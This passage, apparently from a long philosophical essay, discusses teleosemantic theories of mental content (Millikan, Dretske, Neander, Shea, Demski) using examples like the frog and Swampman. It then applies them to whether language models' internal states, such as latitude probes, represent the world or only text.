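*D* ≥ 1 − *η*₁ − *η*₂

where each *η* is the agent's shortfall from the best possible score, divided by the cost of a wrong action at the junction. (That cost is scaled down if the agent may not reach the junction, or reaches it late enough that the score counts for less.) If the shortfall is a tenth of the cost in each environment, *D* is at least 0.8.

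A model of the environment requires more. Yamin and colleagues show that an outsider could decode the approximate effects of each action from the agent's memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do at a range of extra goals, each testing a prediction about the next step.

They illustrated both results in a small simulated maze, where a corridor leads to a junction with one arm going up and one going down. In half of the trials, the controls for up and down were swapped, and the agent could discover this only by trying them. An agent without memory reached the right end 19 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because it often failed to leave the junction before time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time.

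Yamin and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell from an agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the junction, the probes did no better than chance, as expected, since the agents had no evidence yet. When agents with memory came back to the junction after trying an arm, the probes were right at least 97 percent of the time. They stayed at 50 percent for the agent without memory. Decoding what each action would do was harder. For one agent with memory, the decoder's error at the junction was 17 percent, compared with 46 percent for a guess that ignored the memory.

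These results place few constraints on how an agent must store what it learns. An agent that kept its entire history and searched it whenever it had to act would satisfy the theorem about memory as well as one that kept a single note about the controls. A data recorder could therefore serve as the memory of a very capable agent, as long as part of the agent could read the recordings and act on them.

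## Knowledge as a job acquired by selection

Some philosophers look to the past to decide what the mutant bacterium's internal state means, because its present behaviour, swimming away from food, does not settle the question. Suppose its ancestors survived because a state like this one steered them towards food on the left. On this view, called *teleosemantics* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose), the state's function is to steer the bacterium towards food on the left. The state therefore still means that there is food on the left, even though the mutant swims right.

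### Selected functions

A heart makes a thumping sound whenever it pumps blood, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive, while the noise made no difference. A part's *selected function* is whatever it does that explains why selection kept parts of its kind.

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there, and *X* is there because it does *Z*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later accepted. A man grips a live electric pole, and the current stops him letting go. His grip conducts the current and continues because it does so, but conducting current is not its function. Karen Neander avoided such cases by referring explicitly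 to selection. She defined the function of an organism's part as what parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind that type of part. Other philosophers also count learning, or the spread of ideas through a culture, as selection.

A structure can have a function of this kind without performing it. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what earlier pineal glands did for the organisms that had them. A structure that merely covaries with something cannot fail in this way. A selected function also doesn't require anyone to have intended it. When biologists say that a gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin, they are describing its history.

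### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first teleosemantic theories in 1984, asks who uses a representation and what its users need from it. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the time spent waggling corresponds to the distance. Other bees watch, then fly off to look for food. The dancer is the *producer* of the representation and the watching bees are its *consumers*. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls movement.

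For Millikan, the content of a representation is the condition that explains why the consumer's response to it used to succeed. Bees that flew off in response to a dance fed the hive when there was nectar at the right place, so the dance means that there is nectar at that place. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the example of a two-second vertical waggle that means nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If waggling time is proportional to distance, a waggle of 2.7 seconds means 540 metres, even if no bee has ever waggled for exactly that long. The flights also depended on gravity and oxygen, but these are not part of the content, because they were the same for every dance and so do not explain what was special about this one.

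The condition does not have to hold often. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilisation still explains why animals produce sperm. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Even if 19 slaps in 20 were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, because diving in response to the real alarms kept beavers alive. On Dretske's 1981 definition, the slap would not carry the information that there is danger, because the probability of danger given a slap would be only 0.05.

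David Papineau, who also published a teleosemantic theory in 1984, begins with desires. A desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing, and a belief is true if the actions it leads to would satisfy the desire behind them. If a desire for food and a certain belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This theory is close to success semantics, but it uses selection to identify what people want, which Whyte had found difficult. New desires are a problem for it. Someone may want, for the first time in history, to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, and that desire has no past effects. Papineau can reply that people build such desires from concepts that got their content in older ones, but he then has to explain which thoughts people build this way and which have their own history of selection.

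### Indicators, responses and tasks

Dretske's 1988 theory keeps his earlier idea that a state gets its meaning during learning, and ties that meaning to what the state makes the animal do. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on an animal's right. The light produces a state in the animal's brain, and the animal finds that reaching right in that state brings a reward. Learning then connects the state to the movement because the state indicated a peanut on the right, so that is what the state represents from then on. If the light later comes on without a peanut, the animal is mistaken.

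Dretske had worried in 1986 about how far out into the world such content reaches. Some bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into oxygen-poor mud. A bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like an error if the job of the magnets inside them is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, and both descriptions seem fair. Dretske suggested that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways to detect something could definitely represent that thing rather than the signals used to detect it. Barry Loewer pointed out that any one creature learns to use only a finite number of signals before it dies.

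Neander also makes content depend on how a state is produced. She holds that a perceptual system can have the function of going into a certain state *in response to* something, and that the state represents whatever the system is supposed to respond to. If vision evolved to produce a certain state in response to red things, the state means *red*. Light from the object also causes the state, but the state represents the object because the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

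Nicholas Shea designed his theory for brains, where many parts interact and it is often impossible to single out one consumer. He starts with what the whole system achieves. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if this is explained by natural selection, learning from feedback, contribution to the individual organism's survival, or deliberate design. Shea then looks for relations between the system's parts and the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, or a match between the structure of a map and that of a place. A part represents a condition if its relation to that condition directly explains how the system performs its task.

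Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line to a power source. With invented numbers, let the source be 80 centimetres along the line. One part of the machine, *r*, tracks its position, another, *t*, stores the number 80, and a third computes

*δ* = *t* − *r*

The machine drives forward until *δ* is zero. If it starts at 30 centimetres, *δ* is 50, and it drives to the source and recharges. If a fault adds 20 to *r*, then *r* reaches 80 when the machine is only at 60, and it stops 20 centimetres short. It fails because *r* misrepresents its position. Although *r* also correlates with electrical activity in the machine's sensors, that correlation explains the machine's success only because the sensor activity correlates with position. Shea therefore says that *r* represents the position.

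### The frog

Philosophers have compared these theories mostly using one example. A frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves across its field of view. In its usual surroundings such things are mostly edible insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. The theories differ on whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at the pellet.

| Account | What the frog's state represents | Wrong about the pellet? |
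|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Dretske (if the frog had learned to snap) | Food, provided the state indicated food during learning | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A fly, or flying food, at a particular place | Yes |

Millikan holds that the frog's state means *food*, because its digestive system needed food and snapping helped survival only when food reached the stomach.

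Dretske's theory fits the frog less well, because frogs do not have to learn to snap. Suppose a frog did learn, from 100 passing specks that were all insects. Its state then indicated food, which explains why snapping got the frog fed. But if five of the specks were drifting seeds, the probability of food given the state was only 0.95. By Dretske's strict definition, the state never indicated food, so learning can't have recruited it for doing so. Fodor objected that the theory requires a creature to make no mistakes while it learns and to start making them later. Millikan's theory requires only that the habit succeeded often enough to be worth keeping.

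Neander argues that the frog's eyes and brain were never sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. On her account, the frog can still make mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right sort.

In Shea's version, different cells in the frog's eye direct the tongue to different places, so each cell represents a fly at the place where it directs the tongue. He accepts that the frog is too simple for anything about it to settle whether the content is *fly* or *flying nutritious object*.

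The disagreement is partly about what content is supposed to explain. Neander thinks the contents she assigns suit the science of vision, where researchers generally hold that the brain represents an object's visible features before its invisible ones. Shea wants to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that are not food, it will snap at them and go hungry. On Neander's account, the toad's visual states are correct throughout, so they cannot explain why its behaviour fails.

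Paul Pietroski's example of an imaginary creature, the kimu, raises a difficulty for Shea's position. Kimus climb a hill every morning because a mutation makes them like the colour of the rising sun. The climb keeps them away from snorfs, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill means something like *fewer snorfs this way*. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly sees only the colour red. Millikan and Shea accept the strange result, at least for creatures this simple.

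Both kinds of content seem legitimate for different purposes. Predicting what will set off a detector requires Neander's kind, while predicting when the detector will fail its owner requires Millikan's or Shea's. So a tester can't report that a state is false without first saying which kind of content they mean.

### Error, and why maps are about places

Despite these differences, every version of teleosemantics separates what a state is supposed to correspond to from what happens to cause it. This is how teleosemantics tries to solve the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means *horse* and not *horse or cow on a dark night*. If the state survived selection or learning because it helped its owner deal with horses, cows don't explain why it is there, even if cows on dark nights would always have set it off. Each time the state helped with a horse, it was also true that a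 horse or a cow was present, but Shea argues that such arbitrary disjunctions make poor causal explanations.

An error can occur when nothing is broken. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working just as its ancestors did, but on Shea's view it is still wrong, because the object in front of it is not a fly. Failure can also occur without error, as when a frog sees a fly correctly but misses it. The mutant bacterium is probably an example of this. If its sensor works as its ancestors' sensors did, its state is correct about the food and the fault lies in its swimming.

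Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that none of this amounts to truth or falsehood. They accept that evolution can produce states that track things and guide behaviour, but they think that adding a function to a correlation does not produce a claim about the world. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan does not build content from correlation. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but no consumer has the function of responding to the rings, so there is nothing they are supposed to match. By contrast, when a car's headlights come on because a sensor signals that it is dark, the signal's job is to match the light outside, and if it is wrong, that explains why the driver cannot see the road. Mann and Pain think that truth and falsehood here require only a condition that the signal is supposed to match and can fail to match.

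Abram Demski defines a symbol's meaning as whatever something has optimised the symbol to reflect accurately. Demski does not require the optimising to be biological, so a person choosing words or a learning process can do it.

This explains why a map is about a coastline but not the reverse. Mutual information can't explain that because it is symmetric. The map-maker changes the map until it fits the coast. When builders make a house from an architect's plan, they make the house fit the plan. The plan is still about the house, but as an instruction rather than a description, so a mismatch is the builders' mistake. Demski's formula covers only descriptions. Shea's theory covers both, because a part of a system can be selected for bringing about a condition as well as for registering one.

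Demski also uses the idea to argue against the rival view that a set of beliefs is about whatever it fits best. Someone kidnapped and taken blindfolded to Paris might believe they are in London and have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of the streets around them. Their beliefs are still about their actual surroundings, despite the poor fit. On Demski's account, this is because the person's mind formed the beliefs in an attempt to match those surroundings.

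Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, argues that lies, which look like a counterexample, get their meaning from the whole community of speakers. The community keeps words matched to things by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. So when someone says "the sun is green today" to deceive, the sentence still means that the sun is green, even though the liar did not choose the words to match the sun. The same argument covers slips. If Demski says "wire" when talking about a hose, Demski means a hose, but "wire" still does not mean *hose*, because the speaker and the community are optimising the word for different things.

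Demski considered another answer, that a statement means whatever the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. This leads to an infinite regress, because the listener's belief would also need a meaning, which would depend on what that belief was meant to convey to someone else or to the listener's future self.

### Original and derived purpose

A hammer is for driving nails only because people made it for that. Philosophers call such a purpose *derived*, and call a purpose *original* if it does not depend on anyone else's purposes. Teleosemantics needs some original purposes, or it would explain the content of minds by appeal to the content of other minds. Natural selection supplies them, since it has no intentions. Shea lists design among the sources of task functions, but for this reason he leaves it out of his explanation of where content ultimately comes from. He also recognises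 a more direct kind of derived content, in which a computer database represents whatever its programmer intends it to represent.

Demski thinks the distinction is "somewhat chasing a ghost". People design the training algorithm that shapes a language model, and evolution shaped those people, so every purpose in this chain has an earlier source. There are real differences between a person's goals and a hammer's purpose, but Demski doubts that the distinction is the right way to describe them. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, does distinguish machines from animals. He thinks the functions of any future artificial minds will almost certainly depend on the minds of designers and users, or else on artificial processes that may or may not resemble natural selection.

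Purposes also pass from a mechanism to its products within a single animal. Millikan's example is an octopus, which inherits a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. The pattern it produces on a particular seabed has the function of matching that seabed, even if no octopus has been there before. In the same way, a baby's inherited ability to learn faces can give it a representation of its own father, even though that ability evolved before he was born.

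This works less well when the learning mechanism is very general. Someone who hears the call of a loon, a water bird, may learn to recognise it simply because brains pick up regular patterns in sound. Picking up patterns is too broad a function to settle whether the new state represents loons, this one loon or a pattern of sound waves. Shea thinks the state may gain a more definite function once the person starts to act on it and gets feedback.

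### The test cases

Teleosemantics deals easily with the ship's chart. The crew drew it to match the coast so that someone could steer by it, and it keeps that function at the bottom of the sea, just as a sperm that never reaches an egg keeps the function of fertilising one. This explanation doesn't require anyone to imagine a change in the weather. Teleosemantics also settles whether the identical sheet of parchment on a lifeless planet is a chart, which was doubtful if being a map depends on having readers nearby. The sheet is a chart if a spacecraft carried it there from Earth, but not if chemistry produced it by chance.

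The rock represents nothing, because neither its perfect match with itself nor the marks that light has left on it explain why it is there. The faint traces on the computer's case represent nothing for the same reason. But the computer's memory of where the object is has content, because someone wrote the program to store the location.

The data recorder's log also has content, which mutual information and the action-based tests did not show. Engineers built the recorder so that its files would match what the camera captured, so the log is wrong if a fault makes the recorder store Tuesday's pictures under Wednesday's date. But the go-kart carrying the recorder never uses the log, and it would be very odd to conclude that the go-kart knows the track.

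Selection may therefore separate representations from mere records without separating knowledge from ignorance. A bookshelf can hold a book full of true representations of the French Revolution without knowing any history. The bookshelf and the kart both seem to lack a user of the representation inside the system. The people who will read the kart's log are outside the kart, while the sailors who can read the chart are aboard the ship. A reasonable further condition is that a system knows something only if one of its own parts has the job of using the representation. In Shea's terms, the representation must help explain how that system performs its own tasks. Whether a system has knowledge then depends on where one draws its boundary. The kart does not know the track, but a racing team that includes the kart and the engineers who study its log may well know it.

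Knowledge requires more than an internal consumer. The representation must also be true, and on most accounts the system must believe it. A frog that snaps at a pellet has both a producer and a consumer of the representation, but the representation is false.

### Does selection settle what a function is?

Fodor's main objection is that selection cannot favor responding to one property over responding to another if the two always occur together. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly, then a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have left the same number of offspring. Fodor concluded that nothing in nature settles which description is correct, so the choice is up to the describer.

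Millikan and others reply that it matters which feature was the cause. A heart's pumping and thumping also always occur together, but only pumping kept animals alive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping.

The reply is correct, but it does not settle the frog's case, because both features played a causal role. Neander illustrates the difficulty with an antelope. A gene changes the shape of its haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where it finds richer grass, stays healthier and has more young. Every link helps to explain why the gene spread. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to dark specks, so the frog caught insects and was fed. The theories differ because Neander, Millikan and Shea pick different links. Neander stops at what the detector itself can respond to, Millikan goes on to what the consumer needed, and Shea to the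 correlation that explains success most directly.

Going further along the chain risks making the content too detailed. A fly helped the frog only if it carried no disease and no crow was standing nearby, so critics say Millikan's theory makes the state mean *uninfected food with no crow about*. She can reply that the content comes from the least detailed explanation that is still specific to the behaviour, which would presumably leave out crows. Neander's theory avoids the problem because frogs cannot see infections.

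Shea and Papineau seem right that some indeterminacy is harmless in simple animals. A frog has no use for the difference between flies and flying food, so there is no reason to expect its brain to represent it. Human concepts are used in many different inferences and actions, so they are more likely to have definite content.

Another objection is that selection favors usefulness, not accuracy. Christopher Peacocke describes a creature that treats a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and survives more often. It seems to benefit from a falsehood, which should be impossible if content is whatever explains success. Shea replies that the state's meaning depends on how the creature uses it. If the creature uses it only to set its running speed, and that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then the state means *30 feet* and is correct. It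 could mean *20 feet* only if the creature also used it for something else, such as aiming a stone. Human beliefs have many uses, so a belief can be both false and helpful. Shea doubts that a state with a single use can be both.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, a physical duplicate of him forms from the matter there. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his parts have no selected functions. A theory that bases content on selection therefore implies that he has no beliefs, which many people find absurd.

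Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs actually are, much like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water does not show that water isn't H₂O. In our world, the creatures that behave as if they have beliefs do have histories of selection, and the theory only has to account for them. If swamp creatures were common, we might have needed another concept.

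Millikan similarly argues that generalisations about human minds hold because humans share a history, which Swampman does not. Shea finds this incomplete. Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a person would, because falling depends on present properties, not ancestry. A defender of teleosemantics has to explain why content is different from falling. Shea also thinks Papineau concedes too much in allowing that an explanation from present properties would work equally well.

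Shea's own explanation is that content exists to explain success and failure, and Swampman-like systems at first have neither. He imagines two machines formed by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. When they first form, neither machine has a right outcome, so if a random change turned Catcher into Misser, there would be no basis for saying that it had gone wrong. Once Catcher has been at work for a while, and catching things has shaped what it learned or helped to keep it going, a change that makes it miss is a failure. An internal state that is wrong about the object's path can then explain that failure.

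A swamp creature would therefore begin to acquire content soon after it formed, through its own learning and survival. This is much easier to accept than the claim that it could live a full life and never represent anything. Shea also limits his theory to unconscious processes, such as those that guide reaching, and leaves open whether conscious thoughts depend on history. This limit makes his theory more plausible, but it means the theory doesn't answer the original question about Swampman's beliefs.

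Demski treats the matter as a choice between two meanings of "optimised". A thing is "historically-optimized" if a past process optimised it. It is "structurally-optimized" if one can predict many of its features by assuming that it serves a purpose well, whatever its past. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, because one can predict him well by assuming that the purpose of his thoughts is to match the world.

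One drawback of the structural option is that gas can carry a true message about arithmetic by chance. Somewhere in the universe, at some moment, drifting atoms will happen to spell out "1+1=2". Demski doubts that this case can be excluded on the grounds that randomness predicts the behaviour of gas far better than purpose does, because the hypothesis of a meaningful message does very well for that one patch of gas at that one moment. The historical option excludes the gas but also implies that Swampman's first thoughts aren't about anything. Demski could accept that, partly because such a miracle hardly matters for AI safety, and adds that Swampman's brain would quickly start to optimise his thoughts as he looked around, while the gas would just disperse.

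One commenter on the post proposed a compromise that keeps producers and consumers but drops the history. On this view, Swampman's states have content because his visual system produces them and his motor system uses them, while the gas has neither system. The history had determined which of many possible consumers a state is for, and the commenter admitted that this is hard to say without it.

The choice between the historical and structural options matters for Flint's project because his tester examines a closed system with no account of where it came from. On the historical option, two containers could be identical atom for atom while only one held representations, so no examination of their present state could be a complete test. The structural option makes such a test possible in principle, but it counts some accidental structures as representations. Engineers who train neural networks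 have an advantage over Flint's tester, since they can save copies of a network throughout training and see which structures appeared and what each improved when it did. A copy of a finished network is not a Swampman either, because it gets its structure from the original.

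## Whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text

According to teleosemantics, a neural network's states can have content only if training gives them functions. Training seems rather unlike natural selection, because there is only one network, it never reproduces, and there are no competing sets of weights for its own to outlast.

### Training as a source of functions

Engineers train most networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the *loss*, the network's average error on its training data. The change at each step is

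−*η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

| | Natural selection | An animal learning from rewards | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where changes come from | Random mutations | The animal tries different actions | A calculation of which small changes would lower the loss |
| Why changes last | Animals with them leave more offspring | Rewards strengthen the habit | Later steps do not reverse them |
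| What counts as success | Survival and reproduction | Getting the reward | A lower loss |

The biggest difference between natural selection and gradient descent is where changes come from. A mutation arises blindly and has to help the organism before selection can favour it, while gradient descent computes a helpful change in advance. Gradient descent can still confer functions under Wright's definition, which requires only that a thing is there because of what it does, since a trained weight has its value because values like it lowered the loss. It would confer none if functions required selection among blind variants. Gradient descent is closest to individual learning, which Dretske and Shea accept as a source of functions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise treats training as selection through learning.

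Only some parts of a trained network get a function this way. Some weights hardly move from their random starting values, and others change only as a side effect. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, the five key frequencies plausibly have the function of helping with addition. The rest probably has no function, since the network did slightly better without it.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, pointed out that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they work, so the controllers' internal states would have functions too. This seems right, but it doesn't seem to be a problem. Shea already says that a simple machine that drives to a power source represents its position, and we can accept that without concluding that the machine knows anything.

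### The vector grounding problem

Even if training confers functions, those functions might concern only text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about AI systems that manipulate symbols. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up a string of characters and find only more strings. Language models work with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the worry about them the *vector grounding problem*.

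Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. But it has never come across a coconut, so it cannot connect the signal for "coconut" to the fruit.

A small calculation shows how the worry applies to training. Suppose a network has to complete sentences such as "Oslo is in the far …" with "north" or "south". Let *h* be an activation that is +1 for Oslo and −1 for Hobart, in Tasmania, and let the network give "north" the probability

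*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*wh*)

The loss for each sentence is −ln of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. At first *w* is 0, so *p* is 0.5. For a sentence that places Oslo in the far north, gradient descent changes *w* by *η*(1 − *p*)*h*, or +0.05 if *η* is 0.1. For one that places Hobart in the far south, the change is −*ηph*, again about +0.05. If the activation were unrelated to how far north a city is, the changes would be negative about as often as positive, so *w* would stay near zero.

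The weight grows because *h* correlates with latitude. But the calculation uses only the word "north", not Oslo's actual location. If the text had wrongly put Oslo in the far south, *w* would have fallen by 0.05.

This supports an argument that a model trained only to predict text has states whose jobs concern only text:

1. A state's function is whatever it does that explains why training kept it.
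2. Training on text prediction keeps a state only because it makes the next token of the training text more probable.
3. Which token comes next is a fact about the text, whatever the text describes.
4. So the state's function concerns only text.

An example from Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the third premise. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland. Training on text prediction would not correct it, because "Warsaw" is still what people are likely to write.

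### States that track what the text describes

A language model's states could be about the world even if the model is trained only to predict text. Natural selection favours only what helps animals leave offspring, but a bee's dance is about nectar, because finding nectar helped bees reproduce. In the same way, a state might lower the model's loss by tracking what the text describes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend this possibility by arguing that language models can meet their two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The first condition is that the state carries information about that thing. A language model meets it indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text lived in the world and described it. People rely on similar indirect connections. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

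Williams doubts that this indirect link is strong enough, since people often use words for things that are absent, past or imaginary. For example, the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This problem matters less for a fact such as a city's latitude, which stays the same wherever someone mentions the city.

The second condition is that the state has the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so. They expect ultimate functions to concern the world because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can save space by storing the situation and working out the descriptions from it.

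Suppose the training text compares the latitudes of 1,000 cities, two at a time. There are 499,500 pairs, so a table of which city in each pair is further north takes 499,500 bits. Numbering the cities from south to north takes 10 bits per city, or 10,000 bits, and the numbers give every answer in the table. A network with limited capacity would do better to store the numbers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The network developed directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent. Intervening on those directions changed the moves it predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case, because they have fixed pieces and exact rules. They think training on ordinary text gives a model's states functions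 that involve the world only in some domains.

They also suggest that a few examples in a prompt can give activations a temporary function, such as matching colour words to colour values. This is less convincing, because the network computes those activations once and then discards them, so their success never causes them to be kept.

The comparison to bees also has a problem, because nectar itself fed the hive, whereas Oslo's latitude affects the model's training loss only through what people wrote. If a publisher produced thousands of consistent books about an invented continent, a model trained on them might develop a latitude direction for that continent's cities too.

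Shea's theory sharpens the difficulty. It holds that the machine that drives to a power source represents its position and not the activity in its sensors, because the sensor activity explains success only by correlating with the position. For a model whose success consists in predicting words, the reverse seems true, since latitude explains success only by correlating with the words.

The best response is that there may be no simple pattern of words that explains what latitude explains. A textual description of the state might have to list thousands of facts about which names occur near which other words, and Shea thinks arbitrary lists make poor causal explanations. Latitude is a single property that accounts for all of these facts. Whether this response succeeds depends on what a particular network does, so it has to be tested with experiments.

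### The latitude of a city

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied existing language models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to read each place's coordinates from the activations. The probes recovered the coordinates fairly well, and the weights of the latitude probe give a latitude direction. On the different accounts of knowledge, this result means different things for a model trained only on text prediction:

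| Account | What the direction is about |
|---|---|
| Covariation | It carries information about latitude and about patterns in the text, and nothing selects one over the other |
| Usable information | A linear reader can extract latitude, and also any textual pattern that varies along the same direction |
| Successful action | Latitude if success means a true answer, likely wording if it means a good prediction |
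| Neander's teleosemantics | Whatever the earlier layers have the function of responding to |
| Shea's teleosemantics | Whatever most directly explains success at the task the model was trained for |

On Dretske's strict definition, the direction carries no information about the exact latitude, because the probe makes errors and the probability is never 1. Neander's theory doesn't clearly settle whether the state is about text or the world. Only tokens reach the earlier layers, which suggests that the state is about text. But only light reaches the eye, and Neander holds that vision can still represent red things, because it responds to the light as a means of responding to them. It isn't obvious whether the model responds to names as a means of responding to latitudes or the other way round.

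Whether a model's state is about the world or about text affects what counts as an error. Rome, at about 41.9° north, is slightly further north than New York. Suppose most of the training text assumes that Rome is well south of New York, and the probe gives Rome's latitude as 38°. The state is wrong by about 4 degrees if it is about Rome, but it may be exactly right if it is about how people write about Rome.

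### When a matching structure is a representation

The order of many cities along the latitude direction matches their order from south to north. Philosophers call such a match a *structural correspondence*. If *f* gives each city's position along the direction, the match is perfect when *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*) for every city *a* north of city *b*. Researchers have found looser matches for colour, where words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations.

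Williams argues that a match alone is not enough, because matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. For a match to give states content, the system must exploit it, which Williams divides into two requirements:

- **Later processing must respond to the relation inside the system.** Neurons might differ slightly in hue in a way that matches something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain reacts to their hue. In language models, adding one fixed vector at certain layers often turned the name of a country into the name of its capital, though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.
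- **Success must depend on how good the match is.** This is where the choice between world and text arises, because the statistics of language also match the world. A direction could fit geography just because it fits the way people write about it.

Williams proposes a way to test whether a model's states are about the world or only about text. Text often pairs Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations at some layer to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the most common pairings instead, and compare the effects on performance. The model exploits whichever match improves performance more.

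A model that only predicts text could still pass a test for representing the world. When it continues a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first represent the correct capital and then switch to a wrong one. The test would have to examine the layer before the switch, and would score the model on how probable its words were rather than whether they were true.

Nobody in Williams's survey had run the full test. In 2023 Chen and colleagues changed activations along latitude and longitude directions in two models, and found that moving them away from the correct coordinates made the models worse at naming a city's country. But they scored the answers by whether they were true, even though both models had learned only to predict text. They also did not compare the geographic interpretation with one in which the directions represent only patterns in text. Their result suggests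 that the models use something spatial, but does not settle whether it is about the world or only about text.

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman deliberately leaves this question open. Yetman argues that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The behaviour has to be robust but not successful, because someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. The latitude direction could count as a representation under these conditions, but the conditions might hold both for latitude and for some pattern in the text.

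Agreement between different models doesn't settle whether their states are about the world or only about text, either. Huh and colleagues' *Platonic representation hypothesis* (2024) is that large models develop similar internal structures because they all approximate the same reality. Researchers measure the similarity by giving two models the same inputs and comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. For instance, two models might both place Oslo near Stockholm and far from Nairobi.

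Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement between models shows only that their structures are similar, so it cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two models could agree because both track cities or the same habits of writing. Agreement between a language model and an image model is harder to explain by habits of writing, so it is probably better evidence that the shared structure comes from the world, but it does not settle what the structure is about. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the similarities disappeared after the researchers corrected for larger models producing more chance matches.

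### Whether a model's words mean anything

A model's words might be meaningless even if some of its internal states are about the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, using two premises. The first is that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning. In "A bat is stuck in the window", "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which one the speaker has in mind. They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could mean something else in another possible language.

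The second premise is that language models have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require conscious planning. It would be enough for a concept of flying bats to cause the speaker to say "bat". But they argue that a model does not meet even this condition. It breaks text into tokens that often do not correspond to meaningful units, gives "bat" the same vector in either sense, and learns only to predict tokens. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that it has any way to encode that its vectors stand for language.

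The point about "bat" holds only where a token enters the network. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that later layers represent a word differently depending on its context, as with "play" in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model could therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, though distinguishing two senses is not the same as intending one of them. The point about proteins concerns what an untrained network could learn, so it doesn't apply to a network already trained on text. The second premise therefore needs more support than these two points give it.

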